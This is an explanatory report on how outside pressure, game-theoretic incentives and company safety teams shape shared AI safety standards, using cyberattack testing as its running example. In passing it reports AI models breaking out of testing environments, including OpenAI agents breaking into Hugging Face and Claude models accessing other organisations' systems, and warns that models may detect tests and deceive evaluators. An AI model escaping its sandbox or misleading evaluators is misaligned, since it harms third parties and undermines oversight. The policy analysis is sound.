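# How outside pressure and company safety teams shape common safety standards among AI companies

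## What are common safety standards for AI, and who is involved in setting them?

Common safety standards for AI are rules or tests that several companies apply when they build or release AI models. A standard has to be specific enough that someone can check whether a company follows it. "We test every new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks before we release it" meets this requirement because an auditor could ask to see the test and its date, while "We take safety seriously" is too vague to check.

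The standards mainly concern frontier AI companies, which develop some of the most capable AI models. In late 2026 the leaders are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google (whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind). Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, which some reports list as SpaceX, also train large models. Nvidia, best known for the chips the others use to train their models, joined them in the most recent agreement. All six companies are American.

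Three dangers come up repeatedly. The first is misuse, in which a person uses a model to do serious harm, such as shutting down a hospital's computers or making a biological weapon. The second is loss of human control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people who run it and they cannot easily stop it. The third is AI that speeds up AI research, which could bring on the other dangers before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists much the same dangers but splits misuse into biological and cyber risk.

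A company can adopt a burdensome safety rule alone, but its rivals may not follow. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all cooperated, but each has a reason not to. A company that benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself is a free rider. In OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark argued that developers are more likely to take precautions if they are confident their competitors will too. Game theorists call a situation an assurance game when each party prefers to cooperate if the others do. Companies that cooperate on safety can still compete on everything else.

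### Four levels of standard

People use the word "standard" for four different arrangements, and the cyberattack test could exist under any of them. The arrangements differ in who can change the rule and what happens to a company that skips the test.

At its simplest, the test is one company's internal policy, which managers can choose to start or stop. Many companies publish a policy, known in the field as a safety framework, on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is one example. Anthropic describes it as voluntary and has revised it eight times since September 2023, including four times between April and July 2026. The chief executive and a designated "Responsible Scaling Officer" propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that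 also receives the company's risk reports.

Such a policy can leave a lot open, as the cyberattack test shows. Anthropic's policy contains a table of capabilities that call for extra precautions. The table covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems (systems whose goals differ from the ones their developers intended) and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Yet in its policy proposals, Anthropic names cyber risk as one of four catastrophic risks and reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. Anyone who wanted to hold the company to a particular cyberattack test would have to look for one outside that table.

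A norm is a practice that companies expect of one another, whether or not anyone has written it down. An early push towards making the cyberattack test a norm came in May 2023, when researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several nonprofit organisations published a joint paper on testing. Kahn (2023), in *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety*, reported that the researchers named nine capabilities for which developers should assess their models, including the ability to conduct cyberattacks. They wanted both outside experts and company staff to do the testing before a release. The paper was not binding, but a norm exists if three companies run the test and staff at each would be surprised to hear that another had dropped it. The norm's weakness is that outsiders may not hear when a company drops the test.

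A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes without being legally required to, and it is joint when several companies make the same promise together. On 29 September 2026, leaders of the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should monitor its models' capabilities, including cybersecurity risks, during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, an external auditor should assess them independently, and an independent committee of the board should receive the reports.

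A company that breaks this promise risks embarrassment, but the accord created no new legal duty. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no means of enforcement had been announced. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The original text also had no dates. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the White House added some in December. Each company is to hire its auditor by 31 December and have "minimum internal standards" for its technical controls by 31 January 2027. Because those standards are internal, six companies could each use a different cyberattack test and still keep the promise.

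A state can punish a company for skipping a safety step only if the law requires that step. California and New York have both passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, for their models, reports on capabilities and risks, which the industry calls system cards. California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, treats the state's choices in applying it as important well beyond California. The laws mainly require disclosure. A developer must explain how it assesses catastrophic risk, but the state does not write the test for cyberattack risk or set the score at which a model cannot be released.

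Members of the US Congress have proposed going further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills under consideration in early December, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. This role is close to that of an embedded evaluator, an independent tester with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. If the bill became law, a model that did badly enough on the cyberattack test might never go on sale.

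A rule can also move from one level to another. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company safety frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Some of what one company first chose to do thus became mandatory for companies in those places.

### The planned standards body

Companies in an industry can also write rules and apply them to themselves, which is called industry self-regulation. They often do this through a standards body, an organisation that writes common rules and may check compliance. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create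 an AI standards body* (2026) explains that it was modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch the body by early 2027 without government oversight, according to unnamed people cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its founders want it to write rules on pre-release tests and on how companies report safety incidents, and to accredit auditors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, found no account of its enforcement powers. The planners also had not decided whether the body would itself run tests such as the cyberattack test, according to 李's Chinese-language report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.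 Some people in the industry feared that the body would keep competitors out, especially developers of open-source models.

That fear resembles a wider worry about regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) restricts agreements between rivals for a related reason. As early as 2023, Google's Kent Walker asked for legal protection so that companies could discuss safety measures with each other.

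### Safety teams and their work before a release

A safety team is the staff whose job is to study, test or reduce the dangers of their company's AI models. Companies divide this work differently, and one person may do two of the jobs below. All of these jobs are relevant to the cyberattack test.

Dangerous-capability testers measure what a skilled attacker could do with a model. In the months before a release, they give early versions of the model tasks such as finding a flaw in a piece of software or breaking into a practice network. They may test it with its usual refusals switched off, since an attacker might find a way around them. When the model does poorly, they have to judge whether it lacks the skill or they just prompted it badly.

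Alignment researchers study whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. If a model is able to attack a network, for example, they try to find out whether it would do so unasked. They examine its internal workings and set up situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. They also study whether the tests can be trusted. The 2023 paper that Kahn described warned that a model might recognise when people were testing it and deceive them.

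The misuse-prevention staff start from the testers' results. If the model is good at hacking, they build classifiers, which are separate programs that look for dangerous requests and block them, and decide which trusted users to exempt. Before the release, they attack their own safeguards and may pay outsiders to do the same. Anthropic lists all of these measures in its policy for chemical and biological weapons, and the same methods can also be used against cyberattacks.

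Security staff protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who had them could run the model without the company's filters. They also help to seal testing environments, so that a test of cyberattack ability doesn't lead to a real attack. This has proved difficult. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a testing environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed testing incidents of their own.

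Policy staff turn the results into documents and promises. They update the safety framework, help prepare the system card, check what the law requires and answer questions from governments. When companies negotiate a shared rule, policy staff usually do much of the drafting, and they depend on the testers to tell them whether anyone could put the rule into practice.

### Where outside pressure comes from

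Outside pressure means penalties or rewards that a company receives from people who do not run it. Several of the examples below stem from an event in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of the agents' abilities.

| Source | What it can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Ask for promises and publish deadlines | The White House's December dates for auditors and controls (Stan) |
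| Legislatures | Pass laws, or threaten to | Three frontier AI bills before Congress (Hashim and colleagues) |
| Courts | Award damages | A class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in (Duball) |
| The press | Publish what a company would rather keep quiet | A *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff's security concerns went unheeded before the break-in (Duball) |
| Campaigners | Protest and win over voters | Pickets outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters in 2023 (Kahn) |
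| Investors | Demand disclosure of risks, or sell | Anthropic's warning about legal claims in its share prospectus (Duball) |
| Customers | Refuse to buy | Few people would pay much for a car without working brakes (OpenAI) |

These people can make it harder for a company to skip the cyberattack test, but they can't run the test themselves. Executives and the board decide whether to run it. Under Anthropic's policy, for example, the company's experts draft its risk report and colleagues criticise the draft, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and rule on any release plans that depend on it.

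Pressure comes from outside the companies, company leaders make the decisions, and safety staff are in between. Safety staff know better than a senator or a chief executive whether a given test measures anything, but their employer pays their salaries. The question is when outside pressure leads rival companies to adopt the same standards, and what safety staff contribute when it does.

### Timeline

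- July 2019: OpenAI publishes the article by Askell, Brundage and Clark on cooperation between AI companies.
- May 2023: Researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly propose tests for dangerous capabilities.
- July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House, and four of them found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group.
- September 2023: The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect.
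- May 2024: Sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53.
- July 2026: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face.
- 15 September 2026: OpenAI says that it is working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the White House accord.
- 3 December 2026: The White House publishes the first deadlines under the accord, running to 31 January 2027.

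## Why do rival AI companies find it hard to agree on safety standards?

Two hypothetical frontier AI companies, A and B, each have a new model almost ready for release. Both have told the public that they will first test their models for cyberattack ability, which takes six weeks. Each has a reason to skip the test, even if the people running both companies are careful and want to do it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains why.

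### A game with two companies

Each company either keeps the standard or cuts corners, and neither knows what the other will do. The numbers below are illustrative and stand for everything a company cares about, including profit, reputation and its own losses in a disaster.

| | B keeps the standard | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the standard | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
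| A cuts corners | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B keeps the standard, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 by cutting corners, because it reaches customers six weeks before B. If B cuts corners, A gets 0 by keeping the standard and 1 by cutting corners. Cutting corners leaves A better off by 1 in both cases, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way, so both cut corners and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping the standard.

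Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because A would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain B would keep its own. Many people in the industry see their position this way. The Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies that were afraid to slow down alone.

Now suppose that someone outside the companies imposes a penalty F on every company that cuts corners. The penalty could be a court award, a lost contract or a week of bad headlines, measured in the same units as the payoffs. A's payoff from cutting corners then drops from 4 to 4 − F against a careful rival, and from 1 to 1 − F against a careless one. Without the penalty, A gained 1 extra by cutting corners in both cases, so keeping the standard becomes its best choice once F exceeds 1. The penalty can be much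 smaller than the payoff of 4 because it only has to outweigh that extra gain.

Penalties may fall less evenly than this. A reporter or a customer can compare two companies when only one has skipped a test, but if both skip it, the omission may look like normal practice. Suppose that F is 2 and falls only on a company that cuts corners while its rival does not. A lone corner-cutter now gets 2 instead of 4. If B keeps the standard, A prefers to keep it too (3 against 2), but if B cuts corners, A still prefers to do the same (1 against 0). This is an assurance game with two stable outcomes, meaning that neither company gains by changing its choice alone. Either both keep the standard or both cut corners.

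In this game, A's best choice depends on how much it trusts B. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will keep the standard. A's expected payoff is 3p if it keeps the standard and (4 − F)p + (1 − p) if it cuts corners, so keeping the standard is better for A when pF exceeds 1. A must be more than 50% sure of B if the penalty F is 2, but only more than 25% sure if it is 4.

A company may also cut corners without being caught. If the penalty F applies to every company that cuts corners, but outsiders catch each one only with probability q, the expected penalty is qF, which has to exceed 1. With F = 4, q must exceed 25%. If the chance of detection halves, the penalty has to double to have the same effect.

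Companies that adopt standards can draw criticism too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that Anthropic, which he heads, had faced accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture for publicising AI risks and advocating regulation. If such criticism lowers a company's payoff by P whenever it keeps the standard, a guaranteed penalty F has to exceed 1 + P to deter corner-cutting. If detection is uncertain, qF has to exceed 1 + P. At F = 4 and P = 1, outsiders would have to catch more than half of all corner-cutting, up from a quarter without the criticism. If P is above 2, 3 − P is less than 1, so both companies would rather cut corners together than keep the standard together, and an agreement would have no shared gain to protect.

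### Five things that favour cooperation

OpenAI's 2019 article on cooperation summarizes *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a longer paper by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019). They set up the same game with letters in place of numbers and asked what would make a company more willing to cooperate, by which they meant keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety. They found five factors, each corresponding to one quantity in the game above. Most of the examples here come from OpenAI's summary.

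| Factor | Change in the game | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | Companies disclose the resources they put into safety |
| Shared upside | The 3 for mutual care rises | Good norms, set early, prevent accidents and misuse |
| Low exposure | The 0 for being careful alone rises | Electronics makers had to use lead-free solder to sell in the EU, so a rival that kept using lead did them little harm |
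| Low advantage | The 4 for cheating alone falls | A USB connector that departs from the standard won't fit most devices |
| Shared downside | The 1 for mutual carelessness falls | One company's accident damages public trust in the whole industry |

Trust matters less than its place at the top of the list suggests. In the original dilemma, A gains 1 by cutting corners whatever B does, so raising p from 10% to 90% doesn't change A's best choice. Trust starts to matter only when another factor has changed the payoffs, for example by reducing A's payoff for cutting corners while B cooperates from 4 to below 3. Askell and colleagues treat trust and incentives as reinforcing each other. If B can see that A has become more likely to cooperate, B has more reason to cooperate too, which increases A's trust in B. Trust and cooperation can also decline in the same way.

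Askell and colleagues also use "collective action problem" more loosely than some theorists do. An older definition, from the philosopher Jon Elster, requires each party to gain by defecting regardless of what the others do. Askell and colleagues require only that each party gain by defecting given what it expects the others to do. Their definition covers both the prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game in which no party trusts the others. Two people can therefore agree that AI companies face a collective action problem and still disagree about whether trust would solve it.

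The paper proposes four strategies. The first is to promote accurate beliefs, especially by correcting the belief that companies' interests conflict more than they do, since hostile talk about a race can start one. The second is joint research on problems that all developers share, such as creating common benchmarks or finding ways to prove mathematically that a system behaves as intended. This lowers the cost of safety and shows each company what the others are working on. The third is for companies to open more of their work to outside scrutiny, preferably in small steps so that none of them risks much at once. The fourth is to reward high standards and punish low ones through praise and criticism, money and law, or benefits specific to AI, such as early access to the newest computing hardware.

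In the game, scrutiny raises q and punishment raises F. More accurate beliefs can help companies that have misjudged their payoffs or one another, but not two companies that correctly expect to gain from cheating.

Real choices are more complicated than a table with two rows, as the paper acknowledges. Companies can invest more or less in safety, and some will invest too little without meaning to. An agreement may also leave it unclear who has broken it. For example, if A runs its cyberattack test for two days instead of six weeks, the agreement may not specify whether that meets the standard. B can't sensibly retaliate, and a newspaper can't run the story, until somebody has settled that question. A vague standard therefore weakens trust between companies and makes penalties harder to apply.

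### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

Six companies signed the White House accord, and trust is harder to sustain among six companies than between two. If one signatory thinks each of its five rivals is 90% likely to keep the standard, and that they decide independently, it should expect only a 59% chance that all five will keep it.

An early mathematical model of an AI race gives a second reason why numbers matter. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its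 own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

When teams know nobody's capability, including their own, they all choose the same safety level, s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The risk of disaster if it wins also rises by ε, but this matters to the team only in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. Doubling the number of teams therefore halves the level of safety, because each team is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about what would happen if it did.

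With µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because it shows teams when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team can work out how safe it can be without making it worthwhile for the team behind to cut its own safety and overtake. That safety level is its lead divided by e. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leading team chooses a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an 80% chance of disaster.

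Both results have exceptions. When enmity is low and skimping on safety puts a team much further ahead, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. Adding teams can also lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, for example, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because a weak team that takes risks is unlikely to win against more rivals.

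Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reached a similar result about the number of companies by a different method. In his model, each company gains from arriving early but counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. For a company to accept a month's delay, the delay had to reduce cumulative hazard by 5.0% with two companies, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Gan assumed here that the companies split a fixed total of danger. When he instead assumed that each added company brings its own danger, companies did not always race harder as their number grew, but the total risk still rose in every case he computed.

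Gan's model also shows why agreement on a safety standard might not end the race. He assumes, rather than estimates, that three companies racing at full speed face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If every company has to raise the share of its computing power that it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance falls to 53.6%. The companies offset part of the benefit by also moving computing power from serving customers to faster development. A common limit on speed, with no extra safety work, lowers the chance to 6%. A company that adopts the same limit alone achieves far less, because its rivals slow down only partly.

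The result of Armstrong and colleagues is a poor argument for secrecy because their teams choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other afterwards. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. In this model, if firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, and restraint becomes harder to sustain. Seeing a rival's position may tempt a leader to cut safety in a one-off race, but in a longer race it also lets companies discover that somebody has broken the agreement. Frontier AI companies release models every few months, which is closer to the longer race.

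### Is the race really a prisoner's dilemma?

The case for racing depends on the claim that a company or country does better by racing whatever its opponent does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out that claim as a prisoner's dilemma and disputes it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks.) The paper argues that racing increases several kinds of risk, brings smaller rewards than its supporters expect and makes opponents more likely to race too. If so, the table's payoff of 4 for cutting corners alone is too high. If the true payoff is below 3, the companies are in an assurance game even without a penalty.

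Whether rival firms hold back depends largely on how dangerous the technology is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about their own profits and would lose them all in a disaster. When the risk is low compared with the profit from further development, each firm continues whatever the other does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop if the other stops and continue if it doesn't, so the outcome depends on trust. If each firm strongly suspects that the other is the kind that never stops, both race until disaster. With moderate trust they might stop at once or race to the end, and with high trust an endless race between two rational firms becomes very unlikely. Fudenberg and Koh's September paper has a similar pattern, with only racing stable at low risk, only restraint at high risk, and both possible in between.

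So the same two companies can face different incentives under different standards. A six-week test is a small burden, and a company that takes cyberattacks seriously may be glad to run it as long as its rival does. But a year's pause could make the company lose its lead, so it might break that agreement even if it fully trusted everyone else to keep it.

Agreement also depends on how serious executives believe the danger is. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. A company whose leaders all believe this has the preferences of an assurance game. But if its rival's leaders think the danger is slight, the rival has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and will cut corners regardless. The worried company can foresee that and will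 cut corners too, so one company with such payoffs is enough to spoil the agreement.

Some safety work needs no agreement because it pays for itself. Customers want a model that doesn't delete their files, so a company that prevents this earns more. If keeping the standard brings a company an extra benefit of more than 1, it will do so without a penalty. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top" of this kind, in which companies compete on safety. Such competition works best at preventing harm to customers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argued that markets encourage companies to prevent accidents with their products but do too little to make them prevent catastrophes that hurt other people. He works for an AI underwriting company, so he has an interest in the gap he describes, but his reasoning is sound. A hospital that loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack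 may not be a customer of the company that made the model. Trout adds that safety research has high upfront costs and that others share its benefits, so each company has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay for it.

The game above gives both companies the same payoffs, but in practice one company may be well ahead of the other. A company with a comfortable lead can spend six weeks on testing and still be ahead. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be hardest when the frontrunners are close, because saving a little time can then change who is ahead. A company that is behind may have little to gain from any agreement. If mutual care gave the leader 5 and the laggard 1, instead of 3 each, the laggard would do just as well with no standard. It has reason to be suspicious when the leader proposes one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company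 was winning the race when he called for everyone to slow down.

Companies also face this choice repeatedly. Suppose A and B play the game over many rounds, and each responds to a single breach by cutting corners from then on. A company that cheats gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, while a company that keeps the standard gets 3 each round. Keeping the standard is the better choice if the company values the next round more than a third as much as the present one. Most companies would easily meet that condition. But the threat of retaliation works only if rivals notice the breach and there is another round. A company that expects one breakthrough to settle the contest for good has little reason to fear retaliation.

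People seem to respond to what their rival has just done. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 participants play a race in pairs. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half but increased their risk of a setback if they won or tied. A maximum risk of 90% did not make players more careful than one of 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and players who were behind chose it more often than players who were ahead. These patterns come from exploratory analyses run after the original predictions had failed, and the evidence on falling behind was weaker than the evidence on copying. Volunteers playing for small stakes are also in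 a very different position from company directors. Still, players who copy each other's unsafe choices can end up in a reckless race that neither particularly wanted.

That gives companies a convenient excuse. In a conversation at Davos in January 2026, published by the World Economic Forum, the moderator suggested to Amodei that he could just slow down. He replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. He was "very confident" that he and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind could work out the competition between their own companies. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, by the blogger thezvi, criticised an essay by Amodei for committing to the race on the ground that others would go ahead regardless. That claim makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better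 choice whatever rivals do, but it can decide the outcome of an assurance game. A company that convinces itself and its rivals that nobody will stop sets p to zero for everyone.

### How to tell which game the companies are in

A company's support for common rules is weak evidence that it is in an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In both games, the companies get 3 each if they all take care and 1 each if they are all careless, so even a company that intends to cheat would welcome an agreement that restrained its rivals. It is more informative to know what a company would do if it were confident that the others were complying. Fudenberg and Koh quote an interviewer asking Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. His answer was "I think so", and Amodei agreed that he would prefer that. Both answers fit an assurance game, but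 neither commits a company to pausing.

A company's conduct would be more informative. Suppose an auditor confirms that B has run its cyberattack test in full. If A is in an assurance game, it would then run its own test rather than use the six weeks to get ahead. Willingness to be inspected is another clue. A company that plans to cheat wants to see its rivals' results and hide its own, while one that wants mutual restraint has good reason to show its rivals that it is complying.

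Even years of steady compliance don't prove that a company prefers mutual restraint, because a company that would cheat in a single round may comply for that long out of fear of retaliation. Distinguishing the two motives would require looking at behavior that rivals can't see, such as how a company tests models it uses only internally. A company that prefers mutual restraint, and trusts its rivals to show it in private too, would run the cyberattack test on those models, while a company that complies only out of fear would have no reason to.

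## How does outside pressure change what AI companies do?

In the two-company game, a penalty changed a company's behaviour once it outweighed the gain from cutting corners. Real pressure is more complicated, partly because a company can respond by changing what it says, what it publishes or what it does. For example, a company criticised over its cyberattack test might promise to run the test in future, publish the last results, or hold back a model that did alarmingly well on it. Making a promise is the easiest of these for the company and delaying a model is the hardest, so it matters which response a given kind of pressure produces, and whether one company or several respond that way.

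### The threat of a law

Companies sometimes restrain themselves to prevent legislation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model of this. In the model, companies first choose how far to restrain themselves. Citizens then decide whether to organise and lobby for a law, which takes time and money. If they do, legislators write a rule under pressure from both citizens and companies.

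Companies can prevent a campaign for a law by voluntarily offering less than the law would require, as long as what citizens still stand to gain from the law isn't worth the cost of campaigning. Suppose a law is worth 10 to citizens and a campaign would cost them 4. Voluntary restraint worth 6 is then enough to prevent the campaign. If campaigning costs only 1, the companies have to offer 9, and at some point they would rather risk the law. Voluntary restraint can leave both sides better off, since neither pays for a political fight. Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals in American states and found that companies had cut their releases faster where conservation groups had more members.

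If AI companies behave this way, their voluntary rules should tighten when a law looks likely, loosen when the threat fades and usually stop short of what the law would have required. The commitments that seven companies made at the White House in July 2023 are a partial test. *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* (Miller, 2024) found that the United States still had no law specifically on AI sixteen months later. Six of the seven companies gave Miller details of what they had done. Ben Buchanan, the White House's adviser on AI, said the companies had kept their promise to publish a report on testing with each major new system. So several companies changed their practices, and the change outsiders could check most easily was disclosure.

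It is less clear that the commitments headed off a law. Congress had also failed to pass a privacy law, which Miller attributed to partisan division. David Evan Harris, who worked on Meta's responsible AI team and later helped draft bills in California, blamed technology companies, which he said work behind the scenes to weaken or kill bills they dislike. If he is right, a company can avoid a law without agreeing to much restraint.

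### Campaigns and boycotts

Campaigners can also pressure a company directly instead of going through the legislature. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2007) calls this "private politics" and describes a campaign as a demand, a threat of harm if the company refuses, and a promised reward if it agrees, such as public praise. A company threatened with a boycott will accept a demand if meeting it would cost less than the boycott, and fight it if meeting it would cost more. Campaigners therefore prefer targets with a well-known brand and a history of giving way. Some companies fight even when giving way would cost less, because a reputation for stubbornness deters future campaigns.

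OpenAI faced such a campaign in early 2026, when it agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon just after Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models without restriction. Users called for a boycott under the name QuitGPT, and many deleted the ChatGPT app. Within days OpenAI amended the agreement to rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that he had rushed the deal. The boycott therefore changed one company's conduct at least on paper, but outsiders can't see how the Pentagon uses the models.

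The boycott had some unusual advantages. The contract was only days old, the objection was easy to understand, and users could switch to a rival in a minute or two. Many did, and Anthropic's Claude reached the top of Apple's American download chart. But a boycott that relies on users switching to a rival hurts one company and rewards another, so it is a poor way to get both to change at once.

### Customers and investors

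Most customers never join a campaign, and their business gives a company little reason to protect anyone else, as Trout argued. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company said that the incident had not affected its customers' data or how its products worked, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The break-in had harmed another company, so OpenAI's customers had no obvious reason to leave.

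Investors can force a company to be more candid, because a company that sells shares to the American public has to warn buyers of serious risks. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that Anthropic warned buyers in its October 2026 prospectus that a federal investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. This is only one company's disclosure, but every company that lists its shares in the United States has the same duty.

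Investment can also make companies less cautious. According to Miller, former insiders told a Senate committee in 2024 that huge investments and soaring valuations would probably undermine voluntary commitments. Helen Toner said her time on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". A few weeks later, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. While investors who fear a lawsuit want caution, others who have paid for rapid growth may want the model released before the six-week test is over.

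### Public rankings

A ranking condenses hundreds of pages of company documents into a grade that a journalist or a job applicant can use. A company that cares about those readers has a reason to fix its easiest problems before the next edition. The best-known ranking is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks. The index's fourth edition came out in July and covers nine companies.

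The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, such as whether outside experts test a model before release. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven independent experts then gave each company letter grades in six areas, judging it against fixed standards, not its rivals. They could choose how much weight to give each indicator within an area. The institute converted the grades to points, with 4 for an A and 2 for a C, averaged them for each area, and then averaged the area scores.

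| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

Small changes in this table mean little, because the institute added two indicators and a new expert between the editions. The institute also relies on what companies choose to reveal and can't verify their claims, so a careful but secretive company would score badly.

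Meta is the company most likely to have changed its behavior because of the ranking. It published a more detailed safety framework, began paying outsiders who find flaws relevant to catastrophic risks, and rose from sixth place to fourth. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published fuller frameworks in the same period, as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. The law explains why all five companies did so, while the ranking explains at most one case. xAI, however, failed to return the survey for the first time since the first edition.

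The companies retreated where they had more to lose. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. There is no sign yet that a poor grade can persuade a company to give up a lead over its competitors, though it may persuade one to publish a document.

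### Lawsuits and investigations

A lawsuit can cost a company money, expose its internal documents and end in a court order. It can also change what the company does long before a judgment, because a company that fixes its product early can make a better case to the judge.

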